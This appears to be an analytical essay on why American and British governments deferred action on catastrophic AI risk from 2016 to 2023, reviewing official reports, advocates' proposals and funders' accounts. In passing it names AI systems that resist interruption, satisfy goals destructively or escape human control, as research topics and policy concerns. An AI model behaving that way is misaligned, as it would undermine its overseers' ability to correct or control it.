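MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes a *Wired* interview in which President Obama gave a simpler version of the argument. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI.) Obama thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told national security staff to worry more about nearer threats. He said it would be prudent to have benchmarks that showed general intelligence developing, and that if it took three to five decades, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

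Waiting for warning signs works only if they appear early enough. If people need ten years to learn how to control a system and the signs appear five years before it arrives, waiting fails even if everyone notices the signs. Obama gave no estimate of how long preparation would take.

The council's report lists milestones that can be used to check how much warning there was. Researchers had told officials to look for three kinds: a system that handles broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaces several separate ones, and progress on specific technical problems. The problem they named most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

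In March 2023, the UK government described a class of models that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. It said large language models had advanced "beyond expectations" in four years. Models of this kind arguably met the second and third milestones in under seven years. An official who had relied in 2016 on the risk being distant therefore had reason to reconsider well before the next generation took over.

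MIRI nonetheless called the White House report "very promising", because officials had acknowledged the debate and backed research into long-term challenges. Some advocates evidently saw the report as a first step rather than a refusal.

#### No quantifiable risk

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center made the clearest appeal to evidence. In the submission that MIRI excerpts, he wrote that it was unclear whether a runaway AI was a real possibility. He argued that, "in the absence of any quantifiable risk", officials should not discuss AI in terms that suggested a known danger, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs.

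This is reasonable advice about tone, since officials shouldn't describe a speculative risk as an established one. But it is a weak reason for doing nothing, because a risk that nobody can quantify may be large or small. Hagemann also applied a looser standard to the benefits, calling them "on the horizon and potentially profound" without quantifying them, although some of the examples, such as better screening for autism, relied on more familiar technology than superintelligence does.

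Other submissions criticised the fear more directly. The US Chamber of Commerce said it rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. But the main worry does not depend on sentience, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without it. An AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, said most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. AAAI reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it called research on AI safety urgent and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

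Views within industry differed. A Boeing employee wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values. These excerpts can't show how common each view was, because MIRI picked passages about safety and the long term. Across all the submissions, the council found general agreement that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise at that time.

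### British committees and ministers, 2016 to 2021

The inquiry for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) began when the committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government couldn't produce one. When the MPs asked about AI's effects on society, ministers at first named the academies, institutes and regulators that were discussing the subject but did not mention the government.

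The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's hearings covered catastrophic risk only briefly. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society, told MPs that general AI was "an extremely long way away", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Members brought up the Terminator and Star Trek films, and the chair ended the first session by pulling everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss". When the report came out, the committee's interim chair likewise said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of Star Wars, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

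Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, told the MPs that the average expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. When the chair asked what legislators should do, Cotton-Barratt replied that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions and that legislators "should not be trying to create one". Cotton-Barratt advised them to make sure that rules written for current systems would still work if AI became much more powerful.

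Cotton-Barratt's testimony is strong evidence against a purely ideological explanation. He worked for an institute devoted to such risks, had no obvious motive to protect the technology industry, and was the witness most concerned about the danger. He still gave MPs much the same advice on timing as the sceptics did, so an MP who left the hearing with no plans for a bill was following his advice.

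The MPs concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". They wanted others to pursue the ethical issues of testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. Their conclusions on ethics and law don't mention the 10% estimate. They also quoted warnings about growth, including from TechUK, which represents technology companies and feared that over-regulation would stifle innovation and endanger Britain's lead.

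But the committee also proposed a standing commission on AI, which would advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The Future of Humanity Institute and several allied groups had asked for something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of fertility treatment. A commission would have been inexpensive and could have led to further measures. The committee's members came from the Conservatives, Labour and the Scottish National Party, so a single party's doctrine can't explain their caution about regulation or their support for a commission.

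Prime Minister Theresa May was more interested in the economic side. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (2016) that November, she welcomed the opportunities that robotics and AI offered in health care and hazardous work, and stressed the need for technical skills.

#### The Lords report and the government's reply

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than popular fears. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* quotes and criticises this judgement, pointing out that eminent peers had been wrong about technology before. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". These examples do not show that experts are wrong about AI, and confident predictions of breakthroughs have failed just as often.

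The committee cared about ethics partly for economic reasons. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, AI could give the economy a major boost, and putting ethics at the centre of its development was the best way to achieve this. An ethical programme justified this way will naturally favour problems that deter customers, such as bias, over a catastrophe that no customer has experienced. According to the House of Lords Library, by January 2026 the Lords had scheduled a debate on AI that might evade human control, after a warning from the head of MI5.

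The ministers responsible, Gyimah and James (2018), called the Lords Select Committee's report "well-informed and responsibly sensitive" to AI's many implications. The UK government's full reply, *AI in the UK* (2018), was broadly supportive. WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) lists three new bodies that ministers relied on: a centre for data ethics, an Office for AI and an AI Council.

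The reply also set the direction of British policy for years. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) recounts that ministers agreed with the Lords that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. This arrangement makes sense for a medical device or a credit score, but it left no regulator responsible for a system that might escape human control, because such a system has no sector. Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation foundation Nesta, had described the general problem two years before the reply, writing that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

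#### The sentence in the 2021 strategy

The National AI Strategy of September 2021 contains the clearest official acknowledgement of catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. Ministers also promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risk.

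The sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that ideology prevented ministers from admitting the danger. The Conservative government acknowledged the risk even though, as Roberts and colleagues note, it hoped to keep Britain a "global AI superpower" and to build the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance. It had no measure beyond further assessment, which is what one would expect if officials accepted the problem but had no instrument for it. However, acknowledging a risk requires no sacrifice, so the sentence can't show that ministers would have accepted a burdensome measure had somebody offered one.

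### The white paper of March 2023

By March 2023, UK ministers no longer relied on the argument that the risks were distant, and gave two other reasons for not yet legislating. In paragraph 66 of the white paper, the government endorsed a warning by Sir Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, that rushing to regulate AI too early could stifle innovation. Ministers also wrote that they needed "a stronger evidence base before making decisions on statutory interventions".

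Box 3.2 describes a new central team that would assess AI risks, including "high impact but low probability" ones. Ministers gave existential risk from general AI as an example, and added that a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

Ministers who wanted a stronger evidence base had already judged the risk to be "low probability", but the box gives no number or source for that judgement. The number matters because a 1% risk would outrank most of what governments plan for, while they could reasonably have ignored a risk of one in a billion. Tolerating "a certain degree" of risk is sensible for an unreliable product that its maker can recall, but much harder to defend for an outcome that nobody could reverse.

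Ministers had also identified a possible policy instrument. In a case study on large language models, they suggested monitoring the computing power that developers use to train them, which is easier to assess than data or talent. This "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". They asked the public whether measuring computing power might help to govern such models. In the same case study, they called specific regulation of these models "premature" because it could stifle innovation and discourage people from adopting AI.

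In March 2023 the lack of an instrument no longer fully explained inaction in Britain, because ministers could describe one and chose to wait. They did not rule it out, and British governments normally consult before legislating. Ministers could also point to a real weakness in the idea, since freely available models might make training size a poor guide to who has access to powerful AI. However, a reporting duty on the few companies building these models would have cost little and supplied some of the evidence sought in paragraph 66. The department's impact assessment, published with the white paper, did not appraise such a duty.

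Official doubts about whether superintelligence was achievable lasted into 2026. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the House of Lords heard in January of that year that people disagreed on the question.

### The American security commission and the European white paper

Two other documents are useful mainly for comparison, because they focused on different dangers. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report of March 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It treated China as the main competitor and asked Congress to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

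Despite its concern with winning, the commission wanted the United States to declare that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It may have supported this limit on AI, which was meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the danger was easy to picture and arms control offered a familiar way to deal with it. Rivalry probably made other restrictions unattractive, especially any that would have slowed American companies and left Chinese ones free to continue.

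In its white paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI. It normally counted an application as high-risk only if both the sector and the use involved significant risks. A system for planning medical treatment might qualify, but one for booking hospital appointments probably would not. The Commission chose to regulate even though it had economic ambitions similar to Britain's and wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year in AI investment. Its definition of high risk, like the one in the draft AI Act that followed, did not clearly cover dangers that come from a system's general abilities.

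### The reasons side by side

This table includes only reasons for setting the risk aside or for not regulating AI yet. It leaves out the last two documents because neither was mainly an argument about whether to act on general AI.

| Who gave the reason | Too little evidence | Too far off | No distinct action | Cost to growth or rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | | General AI is at least decades away | Near-term policies are the same either way | |
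| Obama, 2016 | | Later generations will see it coming | | |
| Niskanen Center, 2016 | No quantifiable risk | General AI is unlikely in the near term | | Alarm could endanger useful work |
| Commons committee, 2016 | | The field is too young for general rules | | Witnesses feared that rules would stifle innovation |
| UK reply to the Lords, 2018 | | General AI rules are wrong "at this stage" | Existing regulators can deal with AI | |
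| UK strategy, 2021 | Officials must first assess the risk | The risk is "long term" | | |
| UK white paper, 2023 | The evidence base must be stronger | | | Early rules could stifle innovation |

Until 2021, the most common reason given for not acting on catastrophic AI risk was that it was far off, but this reason had disappeared by 2023. In Britain, lack of evidence became a more prominent reason as the claim that the risk was far off became less convincing. The argument that action would harm economic growth appeared in 2016, mostly from outside government, and ministers made it in 2023.

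Hardly anyone wrote that they would act if they had a suitable policy instrument. The White House came closest, but it claimed that ordinary policies would be enough, and the British reply of 2018 was about AI in general. This weakens the explanation that governments didn't act because they lacked instruments, at least as an account of what officials consciously thought, but doesn't refute it. People seldom admit that they don't know what to do, and an official with nothing to propose may find it more natural to call the problem distant.

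### The case that ideology decided

Researchers who study the language of AI strategies make the best case for the ideological explanation. They examine framing, which is how a text defines a problem and so makes some responses seem natural and others strange.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) used close reading to compare the stories and visions of the future in government AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments told much the same story, in which AI is inevitable and hugely disruptive, other countries are racing ahead, and national leaders must step in to seize the opportunity. Their visions differed with each country's politics and culture. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions can become self-fulfilling because governments spend heavily to bring them about.

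The belief that AI is inevitable, and that countries are racing to build it, would explain much of the government inaction. A government that thinks AI is inevitable will not seriously consider whether to slow it down. If it also believes that it is in a race, it will see any precaution as helping its competitors. Officials could then set aside catastrophic AI risk without weighing the evidence, because they would not see holding back as an option.

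Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, analysed a wider set of 49 AI policy documents. Their results give less support to the ideological explanation. The documents blamed some of AI's problems on the dominance of a few large companies, and said the state should both promote AI and protect the public from its risks. Governments could therefore justify acting on risk in these terms. Ulnicane and colleagues criticise the documents for offering little on well-known difficulties, such as powerful interests taking over the process. A state's efforts to promote an industry may also interfere with its efforts to police it.

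Roberts and colleagues assessed British policy documents against two of the government's own ambitions, to build a trusted system that favours innovation and to lead the international debate on AI governance. They found that policy followed a consistent direction after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Ministers singled out new technologies as a source of growth, put nearly £1 billion into AI, and preferred "proportionality" and "non-regulatory approaches" across government. The white paper's light-touch approach fitted this wider programme, while the EU, Canada and Brazil were introducing general AI laws. Roberts and colleagues warned that a growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks would undermine British AI governance, particularly for general-purpose systems.

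They also describe the competitive, nationalistic tone of the British documents as common around the world, citing Ossewaarde and Gulenc's study of myth and utopian hopes in western European governments' AI policies. Because the tone was so widespread, the ideological explanation could account for why nearly every government neglected the same risk, but it can't account for why only some of them regulated other AI risks.

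Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said in July 2016 that the biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of" it. The White House report quotes this in support of more research funding. An administration with this view has a reason to welcome any argument that long-term fears need not affect policy.

### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

Hibbard thought the White House staff were clever enough to know that they had understated AI's impact, and suspected they had done so "to avoid alarming the public". He offered no inside evidence, and the report's mention of human extinction seems inconsistent with that aim.

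Governments' reasons for waiting changed between 2016 and 2023 while their conclusion stayed the same, which is a better argument for suspecting that something else produced it. In 2016 the reason was that general AI was far away. By 2023, after surprising progress in language models, the reason was that the evidence was too thin and regulation too costly. The solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found would have this effect, even on sincere ministers.

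The official conclusion did change, though. In 2016 the White House wanted the fears to have little effect on policy. In 2021 British ministers said they took the risk seriously, and in 2023 they planned a team to monitor it and asked about compulsory reporting. Progress was slow, but cautious officials might also have moved this slowly as the risk became more likely, so the pattern fits both explanations.

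Studies of framing can't distinguish between them. A national strategy is written partly to attract investors and impress other governments, so it will sound enthusiastic whatever its writers believe. Many officials work on such a text, and none of them need hold the view it expresses. Researchers also study only what governments published. If an official raised catastrophic AI risk in a draft and lost the argument, the final version would show neither the concern nor the reason it was dropped.

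The texts alone cannot establish the direction of cause, because two explanations fit them equally well. The language of national competition may have led ministers to ignore the risk, or ministers who had no evidence of catastrophe and nothing to propose may have filled their strategies with the subjects they knew how to handle, which were research, skills and investment.

Drafts, minutes, rejected options and interviews with the people involved would be better evidence of motive. The failed request that started the Commons inquiry is a small piece of such evidence. If the British government had been making decisions by weighing the evidence, it should have been able to summarise that evidence for MPs in 2016, but it could not. This counts against the explanation that officials carefully examined catastrophic AI risk and found the case too weak. It does not show that they had an ideological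 objection to acting, since a government with no settled view of AI would also have been unable to give MPs a summary.

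## What advocates could ask governments to do before 2022

People who feared an AI catastrophe and had money or access to officials are good witnesses on whether governments lacked policy instruments, because they wanted such instruments and had little reason to deny that they existed. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the AI governance programme at Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020, five years after Open Philanthropy began making grants in this area, he wrote that it still had no concrete list of goals that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely.

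### A funder that didn't know what to ask for

The essay in which Muehlhauser said this, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, opens with the kind of success he wanted to repeat. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would reach terrorists or hostile states. The experts briefed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one of the experts stayed afterwards to help draft a bill. Nunn recalled that building a consensus among senators took three to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

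Securing stray warheads would fairly clearly reduce the danger, but Muehlhauser could find few goals like that in AI policy. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

A simple model shows what he would have needed to know. Suppose the chance that AI development ends in catastrophe is b without the regulation, a for work that stays under the regulation, and c for work that moves abroad to escape it, with a lower than b and b lower than c. If a share m of the work moves, the regulation lowers the risk only when

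m < (b − a) ÷ (c − a)

If a is 1%, b is 2% and c is 3%, the regulation helps as long as less than half of the work leaves. If weaker rules reduce the risk only to 1.8%, they do harm once more than 17% of the work leaves. Nobody in 2020 had reliable estimates of any of these quantities.

Muehlhauser had the same doubt about speeding up AI development. Faster economic growth might make countries more willing to cooperate, but it would leave less time to develop and test safeguards. The mathematician I. J. Good had similar doubts about the technology itself. According to a submission to the White House that MIRI reproduces, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, and then warned that "the sign is uncertain". Uncertainty about whether advanced AI will be good or bad also makes it unclear whether to hasten or delay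 it.

Open Philanthropy worked out what sign uncertainty does to the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units

A second grant has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing equally great harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units

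The cost of each expected unit rises from $25,000 to $50,000, even though success is twice as likely as harm. If the funder could use research to identify the harmful cases in advance and avoid them, the expected benefit would return to 40 units. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy paid for research before it backed particular laws.

But the second grant still has a positive expected benefit. Open Philanthropy traditionally looked for benefits worth about 100 times the money spent, and it was still deciding what standard to use for grants aimed at the distant future. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that benefits exceed costs, so a ministry might have had good reason to adopt some measures that Muehlhauser passed over because it was unclear whether they would do more good than harm.

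The essay lists 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. Most of the money supported universities, think tanks, scholarships and career advice. Muehlhauser counted seminars for congressional staff and studies of the computer chip supply chain among the most helpful work. The closest thing to a request to governments was a call for more work on how to show that an AI system is reliable. The people this funder supported therefore proposed few specific laws to ministers.

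Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later gave the same account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016 the organisation already saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years, but they recall few obvious ways to improve the outcome. They now think governments have many policy levers they should use immediately. The funder was worried about AI throughout but changed its mind about the available instruments, as we would expect if a lack of instruments explains the earlier inaction. Open Philanthropy has an interest in presenting its early caution as sensible, but Muehlhauser had described the problem at the time.

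### Three bottlenecks in 2021

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a franker account to readers who shared his concern. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend its money as fast as it wanted. He blamed three bottlenecks:

- **People.** He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world gave priority to the long-term future, and far fewer had the skills to work on AI governance.
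- **Strategy.** Nobody knew which policy goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm.
- **Research projects.** It was hard to define a project that would clarify the strategy if the researcher didn't share the funder's concern with the long term.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He thought agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because more people had joined the debate. Agreement had been easier to reach on preparing for pandemics, which Open Philanthropy funded for similar reasons, and this suggests that the difficulty lay in AI policy rather than in the funder's outlook.

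One reader replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried to settle the strategy. The reader had seen plenty of forecasting, but almost no lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or attempts to build a consensus. If this is right, Muehlhauser thought the work was impossible when it had only been neglected. On either account, an official in 2021 had no agreed request from the people most worried about AI.

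### What advocates had proposed by 2021

Advocates had nevertheless published many ideas, and most of them did not require a government to believe in catastrophe.

#### Research funding

In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute offered the White House four "shovel ready" research topics. They were how to keep an AI system well behaved when people rarely check its work, how to stop it from resisting interruption, how to prevent it from satisfying the letter of its goal in destructive ways, and how to work out what users want without asking them directly. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, proposed 18 topics and argued that companies and universities underfunded this kind of work.

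A government would only have had to pay researchers. One per cent of US spending on unclassified AI research in 2015 was $11 million. An official could have justified the spending as a way to get more reliable products.

MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence, asked only for research and cooperation. It advised the White House against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and AI could do a lot of good in the near term. In the long run, it wanted incentives for developers to work together instead of racing. Owen Cotton-Barratt was similarly cautious about regulation when he advised British MPs in 2016.

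#### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had 26 authors from universities, companies and charities. Its recommendations were very general. For example, it recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are comparable.

The report presents its more specific ideas as questions: whether governments could monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, whether chips could have features that restrict access or help inspectors, and whether researchers should report dangerous flaws confidentially. The stated aim was to draw attention to possible measures, not to make "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable".

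Following this advice would have cost governments little more than staff time and some research grants. They didn't need to believe in catastrophic risk to act on it, since the paper covered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It left out the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, although it described such dangers as real and urgent.

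#### Control through chips

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) came closer to identifying an instrument. He argued that chips are easier to govern than software or data because only a few places make them and governments can monitor them more easily, so hardware offered "one tangible point of control". Governments could use export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmakers, and standards for how companies design and deploy the hardware.

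His reasons were surveillance, unemployment, corporate power and conflict between the United States and China. A government could have accepted all of them without taking a view on human extinction. Export controls need few officials, though they can cost chipmakers a lot in lost sales. Subsidies for an industry can run into billions.

Hwang also warned that this control might not last. New methods could reduce the amount of computation AI needs, and restrictions on chips would give researchers a reason to look for them. He didn't specify how large a training run would have to be to warrant government attention.

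#### International bodies

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) wrote that governments and companies were asking for guidance but scholars had paid the subject negligible attention. This suggests that at least some leaders were open to proposals, though Dafoe had reason to stress the demand because he was trying to recruit other researchers.

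Most of the agenda consists of questions, but it also describes four kinds of international body, in order of increasing power. The first would set safety standards, which Dafoe thought was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would check whether countries complied and authorise sanctions, and the third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would have a monopoly on developing strategically dangerous AI.

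A standards agency would have needed a modest staff, and ordinary safety problems could have justified it. A monopoly would have required the great powers to give up control of a technology that might transform their economies and armies, a sacrifice that makes sense only to someone who takes catastrophe very seriously. Dafoe also gave reasons to expect stronger agreements to fail. Countries had no shared idea of what compliance would mean, would struggle to detect violations, and would be strongly tempted to cheat.

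#### Measuring AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) offered the most practical plan in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted governments to test AI systems on the market, follow research progress, record cases of harm, and monitor who controls the talent, data and computing resources that AI needs. They pointed out that the amount of computation used to build a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so monitoring large users of computation could show early who was likely to build very capable systems.

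A similar programme already existed on a smaller scale. In 2018 researchers found that commercial facial recognition systems performed unevenly across sexes and skin types. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred such systems.

Whittlestone and Clark gave no total cost, but suggested that governments could begin by giving extra money to teams already doing related work. A team of 50 officials at £100,000 each, including overheads, would cost £5 million a year. Over ten years that is £50 million, less than 1% of the £7.5 billion net cost that British officials later attributed to a new AI regulator. Whittlestone and Clark justified their plan mainly by familiar problems such as bias and deepfakes, so governments could support it without believing in catastrophic AI risk.

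However, it would have missed some of the most dangerous systems, because Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information, and a company can train a model without selling it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, describes this gap and treats compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as a minimum.

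| Proposal | What a government would have done | Rough cost | Was belief in catastrophe necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2016 | Fund research on four safety problems | $11 million a year at 1% of US spending on AI research | No |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Consult researchers and study ways to monitor hardware and secure chips | Staff time and research grants | No |
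| Hwang, 2018 | Shape the chip market through export controls, trade policy and subsidies | Low for officials, possibly billions for industry and taxpayers | No |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Help create an international body | Low for setting standards, enormous for a monopoly on dangerous AI | Only for the stronger versions |
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Measure AI systems, record harm and monitor computing resources | About £5 million a year for a team of 50 | No |

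### Which instruments were really missing?

Before 2022, governments could already fund research, monitor AI and record incidents cheaply. These measures were also consistent with the White House's argument that near-term policy should be much the same whether or not the fears were justified. A lack of policy instruments therefore can't explain why governments did so little of this work.

Even cheap measures could have done some harm. Poorly targeted safety research may make AI more capable faster than it makes AI safer. Monitoring could also have encouraged rivalry between countries. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to compare countries' strength in AI, and suggested that the data might give a government a strategic edge.

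In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe warned that talk of an AI race can help to start one. He discussed Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had made it off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects, but media and security experts around the world treated it as a sign of an arms race. An advocate who told ministers how powerful AI might become therefore risked making them want to build it first.

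These dangers are much smaller than those of a national ban or a licensing system that drives developers abroad. A government can stop a research programme or close a monitoring team with little lasting damage. Advocates had no worked-out design for binding limits on AI development, and they did not agree on whether such limits would improve safety.

### The 12 ideas of April 2023

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published a list of 12 policies for the United States that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk from AI, and said that none of them was originally his. Nearly all of them resemble the earlier proposals, though several do so only loosely.

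| Muehlhauser's idea in 2023 | Closest earlier proposal | What the 2023 idea added |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Hwang: export controls on hardware | Controls on the trained model itself |
| Security features on advanced chips | Brundage and colleagues: a question about whether this was feasible | A legal requirement |
| Tracking of advanced chips and licences for large clusters | Whittlestone and Clark: monitoring of who controls computing resources | A licence |
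| Licences to develop frontier models | Dafoe: close surveillance of AI projects as one possibility | A duty for a defined class of models |
| Strict information security for frontier models | Brundage and colleagues: sharing sensitive research only with trusted, secure organisations | A legal requirement that also covers training |
| Safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Whittlestone and Clark: government tests of systems on the market | A duty on developers of the most capable models |
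| Funding for research on controlling, understanding and evaluating AI | Future of Humanity Institute: four research topics | More emphasis on evaluation |
| Funding for defensive information security | Brundage and colleagues: research on security tools and secure hardware | A focus on stopping the spread of dangerous models |
| Protection from antitrust law for work on safety | MIRI: incentives for developers to cooperate | A specific legal change |
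| Compulsory reporting of some incidents | Whittlestone and Clark: national monitoring of harm from AI | A duty to report, including near misses |
| Clearer liability for harm | No close counterpart | The whole idea |
| Means to shut down large computing clusters quickly | Future of Humanity Institute: research on AI that accepts interruption | A physical switch for data centres |

The main change between the two periods is that proposals went from studying and monitoring AI to placing duties on the companies that build it. Several of the new duties cover only frontier models or the chips needed to train them, so they would not apply to most AI businesses. Few of the earlier proposals were limited in this way.

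Muehlhauser still thought any of these policies might do more harm than good. He wrote that nobody had worked them out in enough detail for a government to adopt them immediately, although experts had begun drafting most of them. But he thought ambitious regulation was justified when half the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance that it would end extremely badly. The stronger warnings from experts had apparently made him more willing to act despite the uncertainty.

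He also said that the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. These views make his testimony harder to weigh, because someone who holds them might have been quick to see how regulation could backfire in 2020. His case is also evidence that such views don't rule out action, since he came to support a dozen measures while still holding them.

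### Ideas, people or agreement

Advocates lacked policy instruments more than they lacked ideas. By 2021 they had published the beginnings of most of what Muehlhauser would recommend in 2023, and five years had passed since the first requests for research money. But they had not turned the harder ideas into instruments. A minister who liked Hwang's argument about chips would have found no proposal specifying which companies had to report, about what, and to whom.

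Too few people were doing that work. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that his group in Oxford had almost a dozen members and that the field was still figuring out which problems were important and tractable. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) described AI governance as "in its infancy".

The same few people also worked on several of these documents. Dafoe and Jack Clark both worked on the report on malicious use, and Clark then wrote the monitoring plan with Jess Whittlestone. Clark and Whittlestone thank Muehlhauser for his help, as does Dafoe in his agenda, and Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe's group. Their agreement that the field lacked clear answers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several independent groups would be.

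The shortage of people was probably the main obstacle to a reporting duty, because nobody needed to settle whether faster AI progress was good or bad before designing one. For licences and limits on development, disagreement on that question mattered more. Extra researchers might have produced better evidence, but in Muehlhauser's experience a larger field had mostly brought more opinions.

Governments could themselves have reduced the shortage of researchers. A dozen researchers is a small team for a ministry, and officials regularly pay for work on policies they may never adopt. Private donors had no power to collect confidential information from AI companies or to test a draft rule with the regulators who would enforce it. The policy instruments were missing in 2021 partly because advocates could not agree on them and partly because no government had assigned anyone to design them.

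## Comparison with other rare or unproven risks

Before 2023, governments had little evidence about catastrophic AI risk and few instruments for dealing with it, so the history of AI policy can't show which of the two explains their inaction. With some other risks, governments lacked only one of the two. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike and can search for them with telescopes. Geologists know roughly how often the largest volcanic eruptions occur, but nobody knows how to stop one. In the mid-1970s, biologists had seen no harm from splicing together the genes of different species, but the US government funded most of the work and could set conditions on it. For self-replicating nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, there were no past cases and nothing to regulate.

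### Asteroids: a measured danger that Congress left unfunded

In the 1990s Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids and comets at least a kilometre across that pass near the Earth. NASA did so, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, which NASA missed. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts the share found at 24% in September 2014 and 45% in April 2025. At that pace the survey would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

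The main obstacle was money. Dreier (2019) explains in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that Congress specified no funding for the 2005 goal, and the survey languished for years. On the technical side, Mainzer (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* that nobody had deployed telescopes sensitive enough to spot faint objects far from Earth. For several years, the United States had a measurable danger, a legal goal and a known way to meet it, but hardly funded the work. As with British planning against pandemic influenza, evidence and a policy instrument were not enough.

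The budget grew later, by more than 4,000% in ten years according to Dreier, or more than fortyfold. SpacePolicyOnline attributes the growth to the Obama administration's plan to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon and send astronauts to it, and to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The meteor was only about 18 metres across, but it injured more than 1,000 people. Astronomers had published estimates of impact frequency long before the explosion, but the explosion apparently did more to increase the budget than those estimates had.

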